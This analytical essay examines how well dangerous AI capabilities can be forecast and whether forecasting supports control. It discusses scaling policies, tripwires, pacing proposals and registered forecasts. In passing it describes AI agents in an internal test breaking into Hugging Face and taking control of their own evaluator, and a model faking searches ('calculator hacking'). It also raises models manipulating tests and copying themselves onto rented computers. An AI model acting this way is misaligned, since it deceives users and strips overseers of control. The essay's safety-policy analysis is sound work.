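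Forecasters have found it much harder to predict when specific abilities will arrive. Progress on MATH came about three years earlier than they expected, and on exploits Mythos Preview was some 7 months ahead of an already steep trend. Since most of these errors are in the same direction, a cautious planner could assume that dangerous abilities will come sooner than the best forecast suggests. AISI's experience in 2026 suggests that even forecasters who do this may not adjust enough. The adjustment would also have to differ between abilities, because assuming earlier arrival would make forecasts of reliable office work worse.

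People have been best at predicting which kinds of abilities would appear, though the categories are so broad that these predictions were very unlikely to be wrong. OpenAI's 2023 list covered biological and chemical weapons, hacking and AI that improves itself, and models have since come close to or reached worrying levels in several of these. Abilities within a category can still be surprising. In Zero Energy, the Astra models did original security research, forming hypotheses and running experiments to test them, which AISI had not seen in its earlier simulations.

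Forecasters have mostly predicted scores, so there is hardly any record of predictions about how models will behave. The hacking tests don't provide one either, because AISI told the models what to attack. Ratings of ability are also a poor substitute. OpenAI stated that Astra played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face, so the agents responsible were presumably running on models that OpenAI had rated below Critical.

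## Whether foresight gives control, and whether control needs foresight

By late 2026, forecasters had correctly predicted the direction of AI progress but misjudged when several dangerous abilities would arrive. How alarming that is depends on unstated assumptions. People who expect to see dangers coming assume that somebody will then act, while those who fear unforeseen abilities assume that unpredicted abilities can't be controlled. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) distinguishes "risk evaluation", the ability to track and forecast danger, from "capability restraint", the ability to steer or hold back development when safety requires it. Governments have been able to forecast the danger from carbon emissions but have not had enough ability to restrain them.

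### Acting on a forecast

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that he worried a swarm of misaligned AI agents could, within 6 to 12 months, be capable of taking over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He cited the attack on Hugging Face and the growing share of AI research done by AI. He asked the whole industry to act on this forecast by "pacing", which means that companies keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outside evaluators confirm that they have. He proposed putting evaluators inside every frontier company, then coordinating among companies in democratic countries, then seeking agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step, the only one it could take alone.

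Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because nobody could have used the time well. That year's models could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying them would have taught researchers little about controlling models that can. If he is right, a warning can come too early to be useful. This seems true for research on the models themselves, but less so for security and legislation, which take years and can begin before there is a dangerous model to study.

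Competition limits what one company can do with a warning. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei describes a race in which the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Suppose a company is three months ahead of its nearest rival and needs six months to build safeguards for a dangerous ability. If it holds its model back and the rival doesn't wait, the rival's model comes out after three months. The company has then delayed the danger by three months and given up its lead. Even with a perfect forecast, a single company can therefore delay the danger only by about the length of its lead.

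Companies have acknowledged this problem in their policies. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, committed the company to pausing development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The July version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it won't promise to follow alone. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused and the others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace." OpenAI made a similar allowance in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released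 a similar one.

Each company's reasoning is understandable, but if they all follow it, everybody could see a danger coming and nobody would stop.

Anthropic has nevertheless slowed down a little. In November it put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve the model's security and alignment, and paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at spotting misuse. Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. So competition doesn't rule out restraint, but Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", which suggests that a leading company thinks it has little time to spare.

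### Who could make everyone wait

A longer delay needs an agreement or a law. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind all supported the September essay, and OpenAI promised to admit independent evaluators too. Elon Musk qualified his support. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he thought research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new abilities from the public. Withholding them would not prevent accidents inside a lab, such as the attack on Hugging Face by agents running in an internal test.

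Governments were less receptive. Alberto reports that President Trump refused a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins," and that Xi Jinping called the idea a "Cold War playbook". Trump's objection is about losing a race, and the Chinese one is that America would use safety rules to keep China behind, so more accurate forecasts would not answer either of them. Since then the White House has set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and has recommended embedded evaluators, as Amodei notes in a second essay, but neither step obliges anyone to slow down.

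Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 votes needed to avoid a filibuster in the new US Senate, and says that four in five Americans want to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. Overriding a presidential veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. The Democrats will have 56 and at least 250, so even voting together they would need 11 senators and up to 40 representatives from outside the party. A precise forecast might win some of those votes, though a frightening incident might well win more.

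The second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, outlines the law Amodei wants. Companies would have to assess risks before training a powerful model, submit to independent tests and admit evaluators. The law would also limit how fast AI could build its own successors and set safety standards that companies would have to meet before going further. Amodei still rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and because he believes companies can build it safely.

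Some critics reject even this much. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, told readers that Amodei had discussed aligning AI at length but said nothing about aligning the officials who would have the power to switch it off. He also expects the big labs to write the rules to suit themselves, since they can afford the lawyers. His worry about who would gain control is reasonable, because a speed limit could give the government more control over AI development while leaving smaller companies and the public with less. But it is a weaker argument for having no limit, because without one the same few labs decide how fast to go.

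Others think the plan is too weak. Representative Greg Casar wants to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, 2026). In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz objects to Anthropic's strategy of staying near the front so that other companies copy its safety practices. Being at the front also pushes those companies to go faster, and Mowshowitz doesn't think Anthropic's practices are nearly good enough to justify that.

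### Building the brakes first

Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's AI institute who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, has a different reason for slowing down now. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if nobody slows down. But the argument he made that month in the Hinton Lectures, a series of public talks on AI safety, doesn't depend on that estimate. He said there that no quantitative model exists for the risk of an AI takeover and that any number is somebody's subjective opinion.

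Christiano worries that the industry might be unable to stop later even if it wanted to. A company that built a dangerous model and held it back could have it stolen by people with no obligation to be careful. The company would then be in a close race with them and would find it hard to wait. Christiano also doubts that companies' risk assessment is mature enough to notice when things start to go wrong. People who do notice the danger will still have to turn "that noticing into stopping," as Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. Christiano would therefore slow down until security and governance are good enough to make a later stop possible.

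In effect, Christiano wants to spend time now on shortening response time, because nobody knows how much lead time there will be. This makes sense under a wide range of forecasts. Someone who thinks superintelligence is ten years away can still agree that labs should be able to keep their models from being stolen. The disagreement is over whether to stop progress until they can. Christiano estimates a two in three chance that superintelligence won't arrive within the year, in which case a pause would have delayed useful products and medical research for a danger that was further off. But he sees no prospect of the problem going away by itself. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) quotes him as seeing "no evidence" that progress will slow in the next four years.

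### Thresholds, tests and margins

Company safety policies are supposed to work without anyone predicting when an ability will arrive. A developer names a dangerous ability, decides what level of it would require stronger safeguards, and tests its models for it. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, call such tests tripwires rather than forecasts. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. OpenAI has two levels. A model that could amplify existing routes to severe harm is at the High level and needs safeguards before release. A model that could open up unprecedented routes is at the Critical level and needs safeguards during development as well.

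A developer that tests only every few months also needs a margin, so that the alarm goes off well before the ability becomes dangerous. Suppose a model becomes dangerous once it can carry out hacking tasks that take an expert 16 hours, and the developer sets its alarm at 4 hours. Suppose also that the length of the tasks models can complete doubles every four months, and that the developer tests every six months.

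At one test, a model manages just under 4 hours and passes. If progress stays on trend, the best model six months later manages about 11 hours, which sets off the alarm two months before models reach the dangerous level. But if that model is also seven months ahead of trend, as Epoch AI estimated for Mythos Preview, it manages about 38 hours, and the developer learns of the danger only when the model is already well past the dangerous level.

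A wider margin would have caught it:

| What the margin covers | Months of progress | Where to set the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Normal progress between tests | 6 | 5.7 hours |
| The same, plus a seven-month jump | 13 | 1.7 hours |
| The same, plus six months to build safeguards | 19 | 36 minutes |

If the alarm were set at 36 minutes, the safeguards would be ready in time even after the jump. But if no jump came, the alarm would go off 13 to 19 months early, when the model could do nothing very dangerous. A company that had to stop and build safeguards at that point would be under great pressure to raise the threshold. The developer also can't work out the right margin without some idea of how large a jump to expect, so the tripwire still depends on a forecast.

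Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy* called for a "6x scaling buffer", a sixfold margin in model scale between the level that would set off the alarm and the dangerous one. In October 2024 the company admitted that it had not designed one set of tests to establish that buffer, because its techniques could not predict buffers with confidence. Anthropic's page of policy updates (2026) records that it used rough predictions instead and considered the risk minimal, since abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale. It added that quantitative predictions might become necessary. Part of the company's safety case thus rested on the assumption that progress is smooth. By May 2025 the policy allowed Anthropic to release a model without stronger safeguards if the model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds.

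The 2026 policy relies more on argument. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in great detail in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, and asks developers to make a strong case for safety instead. This is more honest than setting a precise number that nobody can justify, but it gives outsiders less to check. Even the policy's numerical threshold for automated AI research is hard to apply. It is met only if, among other things, Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate. METR's confidence interval for the acceleration on Anthropic's own index is 1.5 to 2.8 times, which includes values both below and above double.

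A tripwire also needs a planned response. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from April 2025, said that OpenAI had not yet worked out what it would do about Critical abilities. In August 2026, eleven days after announcing that it could not rule out such abilities in Astra, the company wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that the finding and the Hugging Face incident had "added urgency" to its work on safeguards throughout training. The test had worked, but at least some of the safeguards were still unfinished.

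The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires some forecasting from the companies that sign it. Signing is voluntary, and companies do it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier their models have reached so far. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain their assumptions. Even poor estimates are useful, because regulators can compare them with what happened and learn how large a safety margin each company needs.

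Another approach is to limit how quickly one model can follow another. When a new model advances the frontier, Anthropic now waits 14 days before using it in research on later models, except for safety work. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, with the option of an extension. If every model helps to build its successor, a 14-day wait allows at most 26 generations a year, a 60-day wait allows six and a 90-day wait four, however fast the AI works. This limit doesn't depend on anyone's predictions. But the rule doesn't limit how much better each generation is, so a single jump could still exceed the margin. The wait may also be too short for good testing. In 2024, Anthropic lengthened the interval between its rounds of tests from three months to six to avoid rushed work.

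### Project Glasswing

Mythos Preview is the best example so far of a developer keeping control by responding to a surprise. After testing the model, Anthropic limited access to a group of large technology companies and more than 40 other organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws in their software before attackers had anything comparable. Anthropic did not need a forecast to do this. It only had to test the model before releasing it and be willing to forgo the sales.

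Glasswing controlled who could use one model. It did not restrict other developers, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was soon well ahead of the old trend too. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, estimated in *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (IAPS, 2026) that Chinese developers were about seven months behind and could reach the level of Mythos Preview by November 2026 or sooner, so defenders had perhaps seven months.

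Large software companies can do a lot in that time, but power stations, water works and factories can do much less, because installing a fix may mean shutting down equipment. In a survey that IAPS cites, only 15% of organisations running industrial systems applied fixes at least monthly, and in most sectors they did so quarterly or less often. An operator on a quarterly schedule would apply about two rounds of fixes in seven months. The programme also appeared to leave out the main manufacturers of these systems, such as Siemens and Rockwell.

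Finding flaws faster can even make slow defenders less safe for a time, because a published fix also shows attackers where the flaw was. IAPS reports that the average time from the disclosure of a flaw to a working attack fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 23 days in 2025 and 20 hours by April 2026. An operator who installs fixes once a quarter is exposed for most of the quarter. Anthropic responded quickly and probably did a good deal of good, but the response times of organisations it doesn't run mattered most.

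### Planning without a forecast

Defence planners already prepare for many possible futures instead of estimating which is most likely, and Mengesha and colleagues want governments to do the same for AI. They point to Britain, which expected a pandemic and ranked influenza at the top of its national risk register from 2008 to 2020. But its planners did not anticipate a disease that people could spread without having symptoms, so their plans were of little use against COVID-19.

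Their method, capability-based planning, starts from a varied set of crises. Their pilot covered four classes: biological attacks, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and AI-enabled concentration of power. For each class they chose three yes-or-no features, such as whether somebody intended the harm, and wrote a scenario for each of the eight combinations. For every scenario, they ask what the government would have to be able to do. If an unreleased model copied itself onto rented computers, somebody would have to detect it, some agency would have to be responsible, and that agency would need the legal power to have the computers shut down. A planner can check whether these capabilities exist without knowing whether a model will ever escape.

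Raters score each governmental power on whether it would apply in the scenario, whether officials could use it in time, whether anything else could replace it, how well it would work and what harm it might do. The powers worth having first are those that help in many scenarios. In the pilot, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every rule for setting priorities. Officials could use some powers against biological and cyber attacks without special preparation, but officials were much less ready for a loss of control. Some loss-of-control scenarios required as many as 12 of the 13 powers rated, and lacking any one of those required could make the whole response fail.

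The team rated only 13 of 65 powers, each at most twice, and puts little weight on the rankings. The approach is still promising because a government can start before experts agree on dates. But it still requires foresight, because somebody has to imagine the scenarios. Mengesha and colleagues note that 12 of the 15 scenarios in an American planning exercise were about terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of powers. Their grid of features is meant to make such biases visible, but people still choose the features.

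Simon Blanchette and Emmanuelle Vaast, management researchers at McGill University, make a related distinction in Down To Earth between prediction and anticipation. For example, people insure their houses against floods without predicting one. The designers of OpenAI's test had not considered the route its agents took to Hugging Face. Blanchette and Vaast want testers to practise imagining such routes instead of fixing each failure after it happens. They add that warnings are often scattered across an organisation and don't reach anyone who can act, so a company also needs people who will raise an unwelcome possibility even when doing so might delay a release.

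In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect AI abilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that AI's effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. Resilience could include hospitals that can keep working through a cyberattack and laboratories that can identify a new disease quickly. Such measures help whichever company's model causes the trouble, and they also help against human attackers, but they take a long time to build. The industrial operators who install fixes four times a year would be more resilient if they did it weekly, and they have long had good reason to. Slow organisational change delays some of AI's harms, but it also delays the defences, and attackers can adopt a new model much faster than a water company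 can replace its control systems.

### When feedback is not enough

All of these approaches need tests that detect an ability when a model has it. In 2024, Anthropic found that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, although it thought the risk of seriously underestimating its models was low. Anthropic also warns that models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests.

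Feedback also works only when people can recover from the errors. A company can withdraw a model from sale, and a software developer can fix a flaw, but nobody can take back a stolen model. Christiano argues that an incident like the one at OpenAI could be just as hard to reverse if it involved a much more capable model. The agents in that incident ended up in control of the system evaluating them. If far more capable agents did the same, they might be able to spread further and have a reason to stop anyone from undoing what they had done.

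Mowshowitz agrees, but suspects that many people do not, and lists several ways such an incident might end better. The agents might stop once they reached their target score, or people might notice while it was still feasible to shut everything down. Nobody can settle this disagreement by experiment. Those who think people could recover can reasonably rely on testing and correction, even if abilities appear without warning. Anyone who thinks otherwise needs a warning before the first such incident, or a rule that stops developers from building the model until they can show that it is safe.

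## What evidence would decide between the two arguments

Most of the evidence so far fits both arguments. People who fear unforeseen abilities can cite AISI's failed prediction about Zero Energy, while people who expect to see dangers coming can cite the measures that rose gradually beforehand. A finding helps decide between the arguments only if it would be much more likely if one were right than if the other were.

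Much of the evidence people cite does little to decide between the two arguments. Finding a smooth curve after an ability has appeared is weak evidence that anyone could have chosen the right metric in advance, because there are dozens to pick from. One surprising model is also weak evidence, since a good forecaster's 90% ranges should miss one time in ten. An accurate forecast of loss alone doesn't help, because both sides already agree that loss is predictable.

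The findings below would be more informative. "Unpredictability" stands for the argument that unforeseen abilities make AI development hard to control, and "gradual progress" for the argument that people will see dangers coming in time.

| Possible finding | Argument it would favour |
|---|---|
| Forecasts of dangerous abilities, registered before training, often miss their stated ranges | Unpredictability |
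| About nine in ten of the 90% ranges are right, and they are narrow enough to plan around | Gradual progress |
| Important abilities keep appearing that were on nobody's list | Unpredictability |
| Measures chosen in advance rise well before the ability arrives, over several generations of models | Gradual progress |
| Warnings usually come too late to prepare safeguards | Unpredictability |
| Warnings usually come in time, and developers act on them | Gradual progress |
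| Warnings come in time, and nobody acts | Neither, because prediction was not the obstacle |
| Abilities arrive unforeseen, but testing catches them before they do serious harm | Neither, because control did not need prediction |

### Registered forecasts

The best single test would be for developers to register forecasts of specific dangerous abilities before training each large model, and for someone independent to score those forecasts. Each forecast would need to name the ability, the test, the pass mark and a range of dates with a probability. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies, gives a suitable pass mark for hacking, which a model reaches when it can solve, half the time, problems that would take a median human expert eight hours. A developer could forecast a 90% chance that its first model to reach that mark will arrive between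 March and September 2027, and outsiders could check whether it did.

OpenAI said in 2023 that it planned to register forecasts like this. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), Anthropic's testing has included informal predictions about whether a model was likely to cross a threshold before the next round of tests, but nobody can score such predictions if they stay inside the company.

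A forecast should also have to beat an easy guess. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, held their own forecasts to this standard at OpenAI. They took real conversations with an earlier ChatGPT model, had GPT-5.4 write the next reply, and counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use. They fixed the scoring rules in advance and froze their predictions before looking at the actual rates. (They had updated their method after GPT-5.4's release, so these weren't quite forecasts made before the event.)

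On the score they had registered, their predictions were no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's. But they beat that assumption for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, where accurate predictions mattered more. Their worst miss was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the actual rate was 35.2.

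These were forecasts of behaviour, but forecasts of ability should also be compared with a simple guess, which here is that the latest trend will continue. A company whose forecasts are no more accurate than that guess has shown only that it can extend a trend line, and that approach failed for hacking in 2026. Howe's forecasts for small networks met a strict standard, with lead times, false alarms and blind tests all scored, but nobody has applied the method to a frontier model.

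### Rare behaviour

Williams and colleagues could score their forecasts quickly because ChatGPT has so many users. The same approach works less well for rare harms. As they point out, a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations probably won't appear in a simulation of 1 million.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) and *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) try to get around this with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. A tester estimates how likely each request in a sample is to draw a harmful answer, then uses the distribution of that risk among the worst requests to estimate how risky the worst request in a much larger set will be. A small test can easily miss dangerous requests that are likely to come up in wide use. If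 one request in 10,000 is dangerous, a test of 100 requests has a 1% chance of including one, but 10,000 users making one request each have a 63% chance of producing at least one.

The 2026 paper applied this method to 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests, using 30% of them to forecast the risk in the rest, and found that it worked. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* acknowledges that real attackers are harder to forecast because they change their requests in response to the model. All these methods need a finished model to test, so they could show whether a developer can foresee trouble in the last weeks before release, but not whether it could have done so before training.

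### Forecasting tournaments

Outsiders can also make forecasts, for example in tournaments where many people give numerical answers to the same questions and the organisers score them once the outcomes are known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes one that began in 2022 with 169 participants. On the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, subject experts and superforecasters (people with proven forecasting records) were about equally accurate, so these results don't show which group to listen to.

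A survey of 421 people about AI progress in 2025 shows how hard it is to write good forecasting questions. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast was almost exactly right for a set of very hard maths problems (40%, against an actual 40.7%) but much too low for Cybench, a set of hacking tasks (62%, against 82%). Many respondents thought companies would be reluctant to report high hacking scores, so a low forecast could reflect doubts about either what AI would be able to do or what companies would publish.

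Another question asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework that April, so nobody could score the answers. Respondents also started from different information, because OpenAI's o3 model raised the best score on the maths problems from 2% to 24% and the organisers updated the reference figures only several weeks after the survey opened.

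Some organisers avoid needing an objective test by asking a panel to judge the outcome later. This has its own problems, as a dispute in the comments on *Introducing LEAP* shows. LEAP, an expert panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, asked its members what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had most closely followed a "rapid" scenario. The average answer was 23%. The institute first reported this as the probability that the scenario would happen, then corrected the wording after a critic objected. The two are different because an expert could be certain that progress will be slow and still expect 23% of colleagues to call it rapid.

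Forecasting tournaments would be most useful if developers' own forecasts were available for comparison. If outsiders and developers both keep getting their forecasts wrong, the abilities are hard to foresee. If developers are usually right and outsiders usually wrong, the surprise comes from secrecy, and governments could remove much of it by making companies disclose what they expect. A registered forecast could have settled, for example, whether Anthropic trained Mythos Preview on hacking, as Millidge suspects.

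### What ten forecasts could show

Suppose developers register ten forecasts of when dangerous abilities will arrive, each with a range of dates they are 90% sure of. If such abilities are forecastable, we assume they arrive within the range 90% of the time, and if not, 50% of the time. These two rates are invented.

A hit is then 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8 times as likely if abilities are forecastable. A miss is 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 times as likely if they are not. To combine independent forecasts, multiply by 1.8 for every hit and divide by 5 for every miss:

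| Hits out of ten | What the result would favour | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Forecastable | 357 to 1 |
| 9 | Forecastable | 40 to 1 |
| 8 | Forecastable | 4.4 to 1 |
| 7 | Not forecastable | 2 to 1 |
| 6 | Not forecastable | 18 to 1 |
| 5 | Not forecastable | 165 to 1 |

A miss is stronger evidence than a hit because a forecaster who is 90% accurate rarely misses. Eight hits would raise an undecided person's confidence that abilities are forecastable to about 82%. Someone who started at 20% would reach 52%.

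The result depends heavily on the assumed 50%. If the ranges are so wide that unforecastable abilities would still land in them 70% of the time, eight hits would count slightly against forecastability, by about 1.2 to 1. The organisers therefore need to define in advance what would count as failure and limit the width of the ranges, since a forecast of "between next month and 2045" would almost certainly be right but useless.

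The larger problem is that forecasts about AI are rarely independent. Suppose the ten forecasts concern five abilities in each of two models, and that all five abilities in a model come early or on time together because they depend on the same training run. The ten forecasts then give only two independent results. Ten hits would favour forecastability by about 3.2 to 1 (1.8 × 1.8), rather than the 357 to 1 in the table. Five hits and five misses would count against it by about 2.8 to 1, rather than 165 to 1. Real forecasts would fall somewhere between full independence and this example, but a single event, such as AI speeding up AI research, could easily make most of a year's forecasts fail at once.

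People's errors are also related. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for RAND, that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same mistakes. The EU's code of practice may add to this, because the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* allows companies to base their required estimates on ones they have produced together. Pooling probably improves each estimate, but the same pooled estimate submitted by ten companies counts as only one forecast.

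Early results would also be biased against the forecasters. If an ability arrives before its predicted range begins, the forecast can be marked wrong immediately. A correct forecast can't be scored until the ability arrives, perhaps two years later, and a forecast that predicted the ability too early takes even longer to score. Counting only the settled forecasts would therefore at first overstate how often abilities arrive sooner than expected.

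### Checking the lists

Registered forecasts cover only abilities that somebody thought to name. To test whether important abilities appear that nobody named, auditors would need dated lists of the abilities people have named. For example, METR's template, last updated in August 2025, includes offensive hacking, persuasion, self-replication, deception and automated AI research. A year or two after the lists were made, a panel that had not seen them would write down which new abilities had turned out to matter, and the auditors would count how many were on a list.

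Broad entries such as "deception" would make this too easy, so an entry should count only if a tester could have designed a suitable test from it. The auditors would have to judge this before seeing the panel's answers, or they would be tempted to read the entries generously.

Williams and colleagues carried out a small version of this check for misbehaviour. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and OpenAI was not tracking that category of misbehaviour. The researchers later found that an automated search of simulated conversations would have revealed it before release. They then registered a prediction that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misbehaviour more often than about 3 times in 100,000 conversations, and a search after release found none. This is encouraging, but one fairly common behaviour is a weak test of the search, and a dangerous ability might appear far less often.

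### Timing warnings and counting false alarms

A forecast can be right and still come too late, so someone also has to measure how long safeguards take to put in place. Companies' published schedules are a start. In May 2026, Anthropic moved the target date for the first phase of its "moonshot" research projects from 15 May to 30 September because it had decided to put the resources into another safety goal first. That decision may well have been sensible, but it shows why testers should use the dates on which safeguards were finished, not the planned dates. Anthropic also doubts that isolated networks are feasible within the next one to two years, when it thinks powerful AI may arrive. If it is right, even a perfect forecast made a year ahead would come too late for that safeguard.

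False alarms are harder to count, because companies often act before they know whether an alarm is true. METR notes that the developers of Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think all added biological safeguards as a precaution when they thought the models might have reached the relevant threshold. Companies then have little commercial reason to find out whether the safeguards were necessary. They could still test the unprotected model later in a secure laboratory, but *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) warns that large studies of how much a model helps people cause harm can take months, while new models appear from week to week. It proposes using studies of older models to estimate a new model's result from its benchmark scores, and keeping the slow studies for spot checks. That would be faster, but it assumes that benchmark scores are still related to harm in the same way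 as before, which is part of what the test is supposed to establish.

A successful warning can look like a false alarm. If a company cancels a training run because of a forecast, the predicted ability never appears. Auditors would therefore have to record how people responded to each warning and exclude from the count any warning that changed the outcome.

Missed dangers and false alarms should have separate scores, because they do different amounts of harm. *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives the example of predicting whether a model will memorise a private piece of text. A false alarm wastes a trial run that takes little compute, while a miss means training a full model that leaks the text. A false alarm about a frontier model would do much more harm. But if a missed danger is 50 times as harmful as an unnecessary delay, any warning with more than about a 2% chance of being true is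 worth acting on, so a system with many false alarms could still be useful.

The remaining check is whether anyone acted on the warnings, and companies' policies are often too vague for an auditor to tell. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve of these policies against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest at 34%, and the median was 18%. The paper also found that vague commitments made it difficult to determine whether companies had kept them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that newer policies are more detailed but sometimes still lack numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear authority to decide. A registered forecast should therefore come with a registered response that names who will decide and what will happen if the ability arrives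 early.

### Obstacles

Outsiders lack the information to repeat a developer's forecast. Even in the 2023 report that announced its successful predictions for GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's size, computing power, training data and training method, citing competition and safety. Companies also rarely let outsiders test models with the safeguards removed. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) describes a partial workaround, which is to ask multiple-choice chemistry questions that are related to weapons but harmless enough that models almost never refuse them. The scores give a minimum for what the model knows without safeguards, though a maximum would be more reassuring. They also don't show whether the model could guide somebody through the work.

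Sarma and colleagues report that the best models often come close to full marks on a leading benchmark within two years of its release. A three-year forecast may therefore refer to a test that is useless by then. Test questions also leak into training data. OpenAI found that parts of BIG-Bench, the source of many of the jumps reported in 2022, had accidentally got into GPT-4's training set, and left the benchmark out of its results. Secret tests would help if the developers being tested didn't control them. OpenAI paid for the hard maths benchmark in the 2025 survey and had access to most of its problems and solutions. Contributing mathematicians learned this only when OpenAI announced o3's score.

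Changes in training method are the hardest obstacle. Earlier trends may not hold for a new method, and developers introduce new methods all the time. One answer is to make forecasts conditional, as Sarma and colleagues recommend for other reasons, so that a forecast applies only if the company trains the model as planned. But this could hide the problem. If a company cancelled six of its ten forecasts because it had changed its method, and the other four were right, a score of four out of four would be misleading, because the cancelled forecasts would also be evidence that abilities are hard to predict in practice.

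### Decisions that depend on the answer

Some precautions, such as protecting models from theft, make sense under either argument. Sarma and colleagues add that governments can adjust employment policy as the labour market changes, without settling when advanced AI will arrive.

The answer matters more for deciding when safeguards must be ready. If registered forecasts were usually right to within a few months, a regulator could let companies train freely until shortly before a dangerous ability was due, and build safeguards for that specific ability. If the forecasts were repeatedly wrong, there would be a stronger case for requiring safeguards before training, setting alarms at much lower levels of ability, taking smaller steps between models and spending more on general defences. If warnings came in time but companies ignored them, better forecasting would be a poor use of money, and the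 priority would be giving somebody the power to stop a training run.

People could still disagree after seeing the same results. Sarma and colleagues point out that an official and an investor may accept the same forecast but weigh security against innovation differently. Someone who thinks that one uncontrolled model could be fatal will want forecasts to be right far more often than eight times in ten.

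There may also be too little time to run the full test. In November 2026, the forecasters at the AI Futures Project thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless development was deliberately slowed. Ten reasonably independent forecasts could easily take longer than that to resolve. Sarma and colleagues suggest deciding in advance which observations should make governments reconsider their plans, and the scores could be among them. With the invented numbers above, three misses in the first four independent forecasts would already count against forecastability by about 69 to 1. A regulator could announce now that such a result would lead to stricter rules, before anyone knows which companies those rules would hurt.
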